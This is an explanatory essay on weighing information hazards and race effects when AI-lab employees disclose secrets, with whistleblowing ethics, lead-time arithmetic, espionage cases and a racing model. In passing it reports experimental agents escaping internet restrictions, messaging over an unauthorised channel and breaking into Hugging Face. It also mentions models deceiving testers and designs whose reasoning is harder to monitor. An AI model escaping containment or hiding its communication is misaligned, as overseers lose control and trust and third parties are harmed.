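# Information Hazards and Race Effects as Reasons Against Disclosing AI Lab Secrets

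## AI lab secrets and the ways their disclosure can do harm

A few companies, known as frontier developers or AI labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and they compete with Meta, xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. These companies publish some of what they learn about their models and keep the rest confidential. The confidential information sometimes concerns dangers to people outside the company.

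An AI lab employee who knows of a danger may want to tell a regulator, a journalist or the public. Besides the employee's promise of confidentiality, there are two objections to doing so. The information itself might do harm if criminals or hostile governments could use it, a kind of risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an information hazard. The news might also push competing developers or states to move faster or take less care, which is a race effect. Both objections are sometimes right, but they are also convenient for a company that wants to avoid criticism, so it helps to know exactly what the employee would disclose and whom it could hurt.

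### Whistleblowing and the duty to limit harm

*The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) defines whistleblowing as the intentional disclosure of information about conduct that the discloser suspects is illegal or unethical. It draws on an analysis by Peter Jubb, who adds, among other things, that the whistleblower has or once had privileged access to the organisation's information, and that the recipient is an outside body able to correct the wrong. Jubb's definition fits AI labs imperfectly, since much of what worries their employees breaks no law. The definition in Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing* fits better because it covers private organisations and includes misconduct that poses only a potential danger to the public interest.

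Boot (2022) observes in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* that ethicists often start from the view that whistleblowing needs a justification, because employees have usually promised to keep confidences and a disclosure can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Delmas treats the risk of such harm as a serious but not decisive objection. One of her conditions for a justified leak, the "minimize harms condition", is that the whistleblower should take serious precautions, such as choosing recipients carefully and editing the material before release. She thinks Edward Snowden can reasonably claim to have met it, because he gave his documents on US surveillance to journalists who edited them with caution. Chelsea Manning did worse on this condition. According to the prosecutors at her trial, the diplomatic cables she passed to WikiLeaks identified people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence.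 Delmas thinks this lapse may stain the justification for the leak without destroying it, given how much the public learned.

Delmas was writing about state secrets, and part of her argument does not apply to companies. She holds that citizens of a democracy owe some respect to the way their state has allocated power, including the power to keep secrets. Nobody owes a private firm that kind of deference. The duty to limit harm still applies, because it protects the people a release might hurt, whether the document came from an army or an AI lab.

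### Five kinds of secret

The harm from disclosing an AI lab secret depends heavily on the kind of secret. Most secrets are of five kinds: capabilities, algorithmic insights, model weights, security weaknesses, and plans or incidents.

A lab's secrets can include what a model can do, or an entire model that no outsider has seen. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that a draft blog post about an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, was in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model with some customers and called it "a step change" in performance. Rivals can learn from such news that a much stronger model exists, but not how to build one.

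An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method, such as a model design or training technique, that yields more capability from the same computing power. Disclosing one therefore tells others something about how to build more capable AI. Labs guard these insights even from people they trust. Anthropic recently agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, "employee-like access" to its systems. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, among them model architectures, which it said have a high risk of leaking.

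Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model, with or without the developer's safeguards. Some developers publish theirs, so weights are a secret only at labs that keep their models closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as catching up with closed ones within a few months, which limits how long stolen weights would give their holder something unavailable elsewhere.

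Security weaknesses are gaps in the protection of any of these secrets. One example was Anthropic's open data store, which a Fortune reporter found. Quartz reported that a Cambridge researcher examining the material for Fortune counted nearly 3,000 files that had not appeared on the company's public pages, and that Anthropic restricted access after Fortune got in touch. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), for a companion article, that the material did not involve core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. That makes it a mild case, whereas a flaw in the systems that guard a model's weights would be severe.

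AI lab secrets include a company's plans and incidents. Bell reports in *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'* that OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised channel to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 took part in the attempts to break in, according to Perfil's *OpenAI despidió a tres investigadores*.

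A warning has to convince someone who can act on it, and including the model's weights barely helps. A regulator can learn that a model deceives its testers without getting a copy of the model from the whistleblower. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that the parties to an AI agreement settle the bounds of protected whistleblowing in advance. Employees could give high-level descriptions of possible violations and point to things worth investigating, but they could share models, data or code only through a technology that preserves confidentiality.

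Warnings about AI labs usually concern capabilities and incidents. The Future of Life Institute divides information about AI development into technical information, such as research papers, data and source code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. Outsiders can often do their job with strategic information alone. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that better social planning requires openness about a project's plans and capabilities, but not detailed technical information. Bostrom is less sure that openness about capabilities is good overall, since it might also intensify a race.

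Dangers that lie in a model's design are hard to disclose without revealing secrets. An employee who thinks a new architecture will make a model's reasoning harder to read, which was the worry behind a September press report on OpenAI's Astra, can hardly explain the problem without saying something about the architecture. Security weaknesses are easier to disclose safely. The public may need to know that a lab protects its models badly, but only the people who will fix the weakness need to know where it is.

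### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An insider's false alarm therefore falls outside the definition, even if it causes harm, and so does a vague unease about publicity. In a post on common misuses of the term, Convergence Analysis suggests keeping "potential information hazard" for cases where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and warns against applying the label to an entire field such as biological research. A lab that invokes an information hazard should be able to explain how the disclosure could lead to harm.

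Bostrom sorts information hazards both by how the information spreads and by its effect, so one fact can fall under several types. Six of these types are relevant to lab secrets.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can come from a general idea alone. The thought of making a bomb by nuclear fission may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to start others working on it. An attention hazard can arise from facts already in print, because an adversary has many ways of doing harm to choose from and publicity about the most potent ones shortens the search. Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression often draws attention too, because people infer a secret's value from the effort spent keeping it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright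 that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

A signalling hazard arises from what an act reveals about whoever performs it. If a lab abruptly postpones a launch, rivals may conclude that it has built something powerful. Bostrom notes that, to protect their reputations, serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts crackpots, and society then loses their work on it. An enemy hazard exists when information makes an adversary stronger and so more threatening. An intellectual-property hazard exists when one firm may obtain information that belongs to another.

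| Type of hazard | How the harm comes about | Lab secrets it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The exact data enable the damage | Model weights; the precise location of a security weakness |
| Idea | A general idea is enough for a capable recipient | Algorithmic insights; news of a new capability |
| Attention | Publicity points to the most potent of many known options | Capabilities with a harmful use; familiar types of security weakness |
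| Signalling | An act reveals something hidden about whoever performs it | Plans, such as a sudden delay; a company's response to an incident |
| Enemy | An adversary becomes stronger | Security weaknesses; model weights |
| Intellectual property | A rival firm obtains what another firm owns | Algorithmic insights; model weights |

Capabilities and incidents, the secrets that employees most often need to disclose in a warning, fall mainly under idea, attention and signalling hazards. They give recipients nothing to copy, so the harm depends on what recipients infer. That harm will often be smaller than the harm from leaked weights, but it is harder to remove. An employee can leave code out of a warning, but leaving out the news that a model can do something alarming would remove the warning itself.

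### Three separate harms

People who argue against disclosure often conflate three harms: help to competitors, help to attackers or hostile states, and a faster race. A disclosure can do one of these without the others. A leaked price list helps a competitor but endangers nobody. The location of an unrepaired flaw in a lab's servers helps thieves but is useless to an honest rival. News that a lab has a much stronger model may make its rivals hurry even if they learn no methods from it.

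Of the harms disclosure can do, help to competitors affects the company most and the public least. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard leaves open whose harm counts. He gives the example of a criminal whose whereabouts the police discover, which is a hazard for the criminal even though the arrest may be a good thing. Similarly, lower profits at a lab that has hidden a danger hurt its owners but are not by themselves a harm to the public. Bostrom does give the public a reason to care about intellectual property in general, which is that firms will invest less in discovery if they cannot keep the benefits, though he adds that legal protection can also be stronger than is efficient. But one disclosure about one danger is far from a general collapse of protection.

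Companies can separate commercial reasons for secrecy from safety reasons. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to publish information about a model's capabilities and risk classification. It lists information hazards and commercial sensitivity as separate grounds for withholding details. Trade-secret law makes no such distinction. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that intellectual-property protection often hides crucial information, and that this is the most important reason to pay more attention to whistleblowing in AI. Even Bostrom, who writes about dangerous knowledge, remarks that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

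Attackers and hostile states pose a more serious problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a New York Times report about a hacker who stole secrets from OpenAI, and the US Justice Department's 2024 announcement that it had arrested a Chinese national for stealing AI trade secrets from Google. These cases are evidence that people want lab secrets, but both involved theft, so they are weak evidence about whether a safety warning would ever reveal such secrets.

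A faster race can do harm even if nobody gains ground. Bostrom's 2011 paper gives the example of a country that cannot keep its weapons secret long enough to stay more than about one generation ahead of its enemy. Introducing new generations sooner does not extend its lead, and it brings both sides sooner to weapons that make war more destructive. A leak could do similar harm among AI labs if it left their ranking unchanged but gave all of them less time for safety work. The effect is worse when the leak also narrows the gap. In his paper on openness, Bostrom points out that a leading developer with close competitors may be unable to pause for safety work without losing its lead, possibly to someone less careful.

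### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, endorsed by the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' capabilities and safeguards that outsiders do not, and that the companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from speaking. They also said ordinary whistleblower protections offered little help because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

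The signatories asked companies for four commitments. Companies should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding financial benefits they have already earned. They should provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They should also let staff raise concerns with the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are appropriately protected. Finally, they should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. In return, the signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public.

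The last two commitments can look inconsistent, since one protects trade secrets and the other shields people who share confidential information. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, reconciles them in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* by separating the two terms. He defines trade secrets and intellectual property as information about how internal systems work that another organisation could use to replicate them, and confidential information as anything non-public, including internal discussions and safety work that gives no competitive advantage. On his reading, employees may use confidential information, but not trade secrets, in open criticism. The final commitment is a fallback that covers all confidential information related to the concern, including trade secrets. He gives the example of an employee who reports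 a concern anonymously, gets no answer within a 30-day response period, and then talks to a reporter while keeping the confidential content to a minimum. He contrasts this with an employee who ignores a working process and posts a rant that includes intellectual property.

According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate is needed, and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, led by board members and company safety leaders. Both are internal, whereas the signatories wanted a way to raise concerns with regulators and an independent body as well.

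The letter also has a gap, because its explicit proviso protects what a company owns rather than information that could hurt the public. A phrase that reliably gets a model to drop its safeguards may have almost no commercial value and still be dangerous to publish. The signatories' promise to avoid unnecessary releases would probably cover such a phrase, but none of the four commitments mentions that kind of detail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which cites the letter, recommends a clear process for whistleblowers partly to manage the disclosure of trade secrets and partly because someone could misuse the information to undermine safety and security.

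## Estimating what rivals and attackers would gain

The harm from disclosing a lab secret depends on the marginal gain, meaning what a recipient can do after the disclosure that it could not soon have done without it. Suppose a rival would have worked out a technique by June and instead reads about it in March. It gains three months, since it was going to have the technique anyway. Five questions, taken in this order, give a rough estimate:

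1. Does the recipient already know the secret?
2. How soon would it find out anyway?
3. Can it use the information, given its computing power and staff?
4. How long does the advantage last?
5. If the secret is a weakness, can someone patch it first?

If the recipient already knows the secret, the other questions don't matter. Otherwise, the answers can differ a lot between recipients. A rival lab could use almost any information about building AI models but probably knows much of it already, while a criminal may know none of it and be unable to use most of it. An employee therefore has to answer the questions separately for each recipient who could do serious harm, and a public disclosure reaches all of them.

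People inside a company find it hard to judge what its rivals know. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck reports hearing that OpenAI was secretive about training models to reason in writing, but wrongly assumed that other companies already knew about it. Insiders can also make the opposite mistake and assume that rivals don't know anything confidential. Buck, who works outside the big labs, says he often gets good gossip about one of them from friends at another.

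### What each kind of secret gives away

A bare claim that a model can do something gives rivals no method, but it can still help them. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which other labs see a breakthrough, realise they can do it too, and put effort into copying it. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. But AlphaFold 2 had been released, and a warning that a lab has an unreleased model with alarming skills gives a rival much less to work from.

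News of a capability also usually becomes public soon anyway. Buck notes that companies now tend to deploy models soon after they finish training and evaluating them, and that Anthropic published evaluation results for Claude Mythos, which it had no plans to release, a month after it began using the model internally. If an employee had revealed the same results a week after that internal launch, rivals would have learned them about three weeks earlier. Rivals would gain more if the company never meant to announce the capability, but outsiders would then also have more need of the warning.

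Algorithmic insights can be very useful to a rival. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), describes them as often compact, broadly applicable and easy to transfer. They can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. One example is the looped transformer, which Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*. An ordinary language model passes its data through each layer of the network in turn, whereas a looped one sends the data through the same block of layers several times. According to Kahn, studies have found that this can match the performance of a standard design with 50% to 90% less computing power.

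A competent rival could have got the one-sentence description of the method from those studies. Learning that a leading lab uses the method would only give the rival a reason to think it works at scale. The rival would still need to run many experiments to turn the description into a working model. Epoch AI points out that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they would hardly need to do if knowing about other labs' methods were enough.

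Rivals or attackers who obtain a model's weights gain nearly everything at once, and according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind the model. Public release is also permanent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that once weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards and share copies that nobody can monitor. But stolen or leaked weights give an advantage only until open models catch up.

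A security flaw is dangerous until the fix reaches the affected systems, and almost worthless to attackers afterwards. Until then, publishing the fix can itself help them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's research, includes an October 2026 test with GLM 5.3, a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) whose weights anyone can download. The model turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with such a tool needs only a hint of where the weakness lies, which is why people who find flaws usually tell the owner before the public.

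A general statement that a lab's security is poor gives attackers much less, because they are already trying to break in. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model in July to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach some of the company's internal systems. In October another startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had got into Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive model details. An employee who tells a regulator that security is weak, without saying where, adds little to what firms like these can find out themselves.

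### Converting an insight into months

For algorithmic insights it is possible to put the gain into numbers. The usual measure is lead time, which is how many months one developer is ahead of another. A developer's effective compute is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, then after t months it is G^(t/12) times what it was. An insight that lets a follower do k times as much with the same hardware moves the follower forward by as much as the leader moves in t months, where G^(t/12) = k. Solving for t gives

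months gained = 12 × ln(k) / ln(G)

Suppose an insight triples efficiency, so k = 3, while the leader's computing power grows fivefold a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so G = 5 × 3 = 15. The insight is then worth ln(3)/ln(15) ≈ 1.10/2.71 ≈ 0.41 years, or about 4.9 months.

The rival may already have the insight or be unable to use it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it lacks the insight and, if so, a 60% chance that it can use it. The expected gain is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 4.9 months, or about 1.5 months.

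These inputs are illustrative, and only the threefold growth in efficiency is based on a measurement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a threefold gain a year. Setting k = 3 is therefore very generous, because it assumes that one secret is worth a whole year of the field's algorithmic progress. The table shows how the result varies with k and G, before any discount for probability.

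| Efficiency multiplier (k) | Slower growth (G = 6) | Base case (G = 15) | Faster growth (G = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 months | 0.8 months | 0.6 months |
| 2 | 4.6 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 3 | 7.4 months | 4.9 months | 3.9 months |
| 10 | 15.4 months | 10.2 months | 8.1 months |

An insight of a given size is worth fewer months when the field moves faster, although more happens in each of those months. The probabilities matter at least as much as the growth rate. With k = 3 and G = 15, a rival with a 90% chance of lacking the insight and a 90% chance of being able to use it gains an expected 3.9 months. If the chance that it lacks the insight is only 10%, the expected gain falls to about 13 days. The savings that Kahn cites for looped Transformers correspond to k between 2 and 10, or three to ten months in the base case. But the studies were public, so a 10% chance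 that a leading rival had missed the idea seems fair. With a 60% chance that the rival could use it, the expected gain is less than three weeks even at the top of that range.

The expected gain in the worked example averages a 70% chance that the rival gains nothing and a 30% chance that it gains 4.9 months. For someone who mainly fears the bad outcome, 4.9 months is the more relevant figure. The 60% also has to be the chance that a rival can use the insight if it doesn't already have it. Rivals that have missed an important technique often have less computing power and fewer experienced staff, so the true figure may be lower.

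The formula also assumes that the rival benefits immediately. Epoch AI observes that even a developer that instantly understood a closed model's innovations would need a new training run, which would take perhaps three months, while the leader kept making progress. If the leader is going to publish the method next month anyway, the leak brings the rival's next model forward by a month at most, whatever k is.

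How long the advantage then lasts depends on what else the rival is learning. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, models a follower catching up with a leader that has halted. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, a, each month. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge by any route, closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. Starting from a gap of G₀, the follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy, so catching up takes longer than the original lead.

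The paper adopts a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a lead of four to eight months would take roughly twelve months to close. For that to hold, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress at the halt if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six, and 58% if it is eight. According to the paper, its model implies these shares and nobody has measured them directly.

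The same equations can model a one-off leak. With a six-month lead, diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month. If a leak cuts the lead to four and a half months and the leader keeps up its old pace, the follower has less left to copy, so it gradually slips back and loses half of its gain in about five months. If the leader halts after the leak, the follower draws level in a little over ten months instead of twelve. The model is very simple, and it would understate the harm if the leaked insight helped the follower make further discoveries of its own. But it suggests that an early gain of 1.5 months shouldn't be treated as permanent.

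### How fast secrets already spread

Past lags between AI developers are some evidence of how soon a rival would learn something anyway. Epoch AI estimated that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day, it measured the lag from the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's strongest open model. The lag was six months on a stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

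Estimates of the lag for particular skills and countries are somewhat longer. In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

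The real gaps may be larger. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading labs don't always release their best models. Buck adds that developers of open models probably train them heavily on the outputs of closed ones, so their algorithms may be further behind than their scores. If so, a rival that looks four months behind could gain more from a leaked insight than its position suggests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about usefulness, arguing that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1, while the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

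Even if rivals match a leader's overall performance within four months, they may not have learned all of its secrets. A rival can reach the same performance by a different method, and if it then learned the leader's method, it could add that to its own.

R1 is also the best-known case of fast copying. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers), in September 2024, after keeping the work secret for about ten months, by Buck's count. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls the first really capable open reasoning model. So OpenAI's advantage was largely gone a few months after the launch.

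People who fear disclosure can fairly cite this as evidence that news of a breakthrough spurs rivals to pursue it. But o1's release gave rivals much more than news, because anyone could use and test the model, and DeepSeek may already have been working on similar methods. The sequence can't show what a two-line warning about o1 in early 2024 would have done. Rivals have also taken longer to catch up in other cases, such as the more than a year it took open models to match GPT-4.

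Buck tried to estimate the total value of inside information by asking how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as a job with full access at a frontier lab. His median guess was 2.5 months, close to the median view of the lab employees he asked. He was judging what would help him make AI go well, not what would help a rival build a model, and he is better connected than most outsiders. Still, if everything an employee knows is worth a couple of months of foresight to someone like him, a single piece of that knowledge is usually worth much less.

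#### Job moves and distillation

Secrets move between labs even when nobody discloses them to the public, because researchers who change employers take what they know with them. Even an honest researcher who copies no files will remember which experiments failed. Some job changes end in court. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* mentions that xAI has sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk describe several disputes in which companies allege that departing employees took model-related secrets in their last days and went straight to a competitor. All three are lawyers who advise companies on preventing the loss of trade secrets.

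Job moves help stronger labs as well as weaker ones. Epoch AI notes that researchers leave poorer labs and universities for the richest ones, and that big labs learn from published work and open models. A public disclosure would likewise help every competitor that can use it, including the best-funded.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It requires only access to the stronger model, which customers have. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude. Epoch AI reports that about four billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and that MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens from exchanges with Claude.

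Distilled models perform worse than the models they copy. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, R1 scores 71.5%, one distilled model scores 62.1%, and a smaller one with 1.5 billion parameters scores 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but not by enough to close the tenfold gap between some Chinese labs and the richest American ones. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

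Once a model is on sale, rivals can learn far more from its outputs than from an employee's description of what it can do. They can't distill an unreleased model, so news about it could tell them more, though it still wouldn't give them a method. The looped designs that Kahn describes may make distillation harder, because part of the model's reasoning never appears as text for a rival to copy.

#### Espionage

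In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Justice Department had announced his arrest in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026), he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI technology and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying Google's technology.

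In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing.

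The case shows how hard it is to judge what a recipient could do with stolen material. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but at sentencing the same judge described a systematic and brazen attempt to take Google's property. Ding had documents about chips, networking and the software that coordinates thousands of processors. To profit from them, he would also have needed the hardware, a great deal of money and a team of engineers. The reports describe a pitch to investors but mention no finished supercomputer.

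In a newer case, still unproven, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that he is charged with interception of oral communications and that the complaint does not explain what he meant to do with the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. According to dpa-AFX's *Saudi Man Arrested For Installing 'sophisticated' Recording Device In OpenAI Office* (2026), executives often used the room to discuss proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. If the charge is true, someone thought recording such conversations was worth committing a serious crime. That is some evidence that even general information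 about a lab's progress has value to a spy, but it doesn't show how much.

OpenAI employees had warned for years that security was lax. According to the Reuters report carried by NDTV, anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories. By OpenAI's account, the outsider who took details of GPT-4 in 2023 got them from Slack channels open to the whole company. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic says it expects people to keep applying for jobs there under false identities.

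### Whether one more disclosure matters

An employee's disclosure may make a real difference, though some people conclude otherwise because secrets leak anyway. On the *Agreements Have a Clock* model, most of a follower's progress already comes from diffusion, so the effect of one more secret would be hard to notice. But any particular secret may not be among those that spread. OpenAI's work on o1 stayed secret for ten months, though gossip presumably continued as usual. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) allows that some of a frontier company's innovations may never reach the rest of the industry, because they depend on its own data, on secrecy or on its particular mix of models and hardware, and that this could slow the developers trying to catch up. Even if one foreign intelligence service has stolen a secret, everyone else may still not know it.

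Others argue that these same short lags make a disclosure worse, because there is so little lead to lose. If a careful developer is only four months ahead, a leak worth 1.5 months erases more than a third of its lead. The world may need that lead too. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare, before anyone can download the same hacking abilities without safeguards.

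This argument is sound when a leak is worth that much, but few would be. The 1.5-month figure assumes an insight equal to a year of the field's algorithmic progress. An insight that makes training 20% more efficient is worth about 0.8 months in the base case and about a week after the same discounts. A warning that contains no method has no k to put into the formula and affects rivals through their motivation instead. The argument also assumes that the leader would spend the extra months on safety.

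How much rivals and attackers would gain therefore depends on what is disclosed. Rivals will soon learn about capabilities that a company is about to announce, and they can already read ideas in the research literature. A lab that objects to disclosing either should be able to name a rival that would benefit and say roughly how many months it would gain. For weights, unpatched flaws and unpublished insights with a large k, the burden of justification falls on the person who wants to disclose them. A warning rarely needs to include any of these in full.

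The estimates could also change quickly. Buck expects insiders' information advantage to shrink in the near term as competition pushes companies to release models sooner. But if one company pulled well ahead, for instance because its own models were speeding up its research, it would face less pressure to release anything, and its secrets would be worth far more to a rival than the lags of 2026 suggest. Buck worries that this is also when outsiders would most need to know what was happening.

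## Judging whether a disclosure would speed up or slow down a race

A warning can change how rival labs behave even if it reveals no technical methods. Rivals may cut their own testing short to catch up, or they may become alarmed and call for limits on everyone. An employee needs some way to judge which reaction is more likely.

### How news changes a race

The most familiar way a disclosure speeds up a race is by showing a rival that it is behind. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of Sputnik. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, the US government underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After the launch he sped up the delayed American programme, and the United States had its own satellite in orbit by the end of January 1958.

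Investors and governments react too. News that a technology works can draw money and new competitors into a field, or persuade officials to treat it as a national contest. As American and British officials grew surer that an atomic bomb was feasible, the United States drastically raised its spending on the work, which reached 0.4% of American GDP by 1944 under the Manhattan Project.

A disclosure can also make a risky method look normal. If labs learn that a leading competitor uses a technique they had avoided as unsafe, they start to see their caution as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has raised concerns about an industry-wide race toward models that nobody can monitor, according to Hindustan Times.

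Disclosure can also slow a race. Companies that learn of a danger they all share may become more careful. Legislators can regulate a danger once they know about it, and if the rules bind every company, none has to fear being the only one to slow down. Companies can also agree on limits themselves, which is easier if each can see whether the others are complying.

A developer that learns it is far ahead can take more care with less risk of being overtaken. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. But a comfortable lead doesn't always produce caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an observation by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

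### A model in which caution costs speed

One disclosure can set off several of these reactions at once, and game theory offers some help in predicting which will dominate. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

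Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, and dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so recklessness helps a lot if µ is 1 and very little if µ is 10.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other. The arithmetic is easiest with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2.

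In the no-information case, neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Both choose the same safety level s, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which is ε/2. A win is worth s more to it than a loss, so it gains sε/2. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now ε more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. This reduction is larger than the gain unless s = 1, so both teams choose complete safety and the probability of disaster is zero.

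In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2 and one with 1.6 chooses 0.8. A weak team takes more risk because it would probably lose if it were careful, and its own precautions matter only if it wins. The more capable team still wins every time. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the probability of disaster is 1/3.

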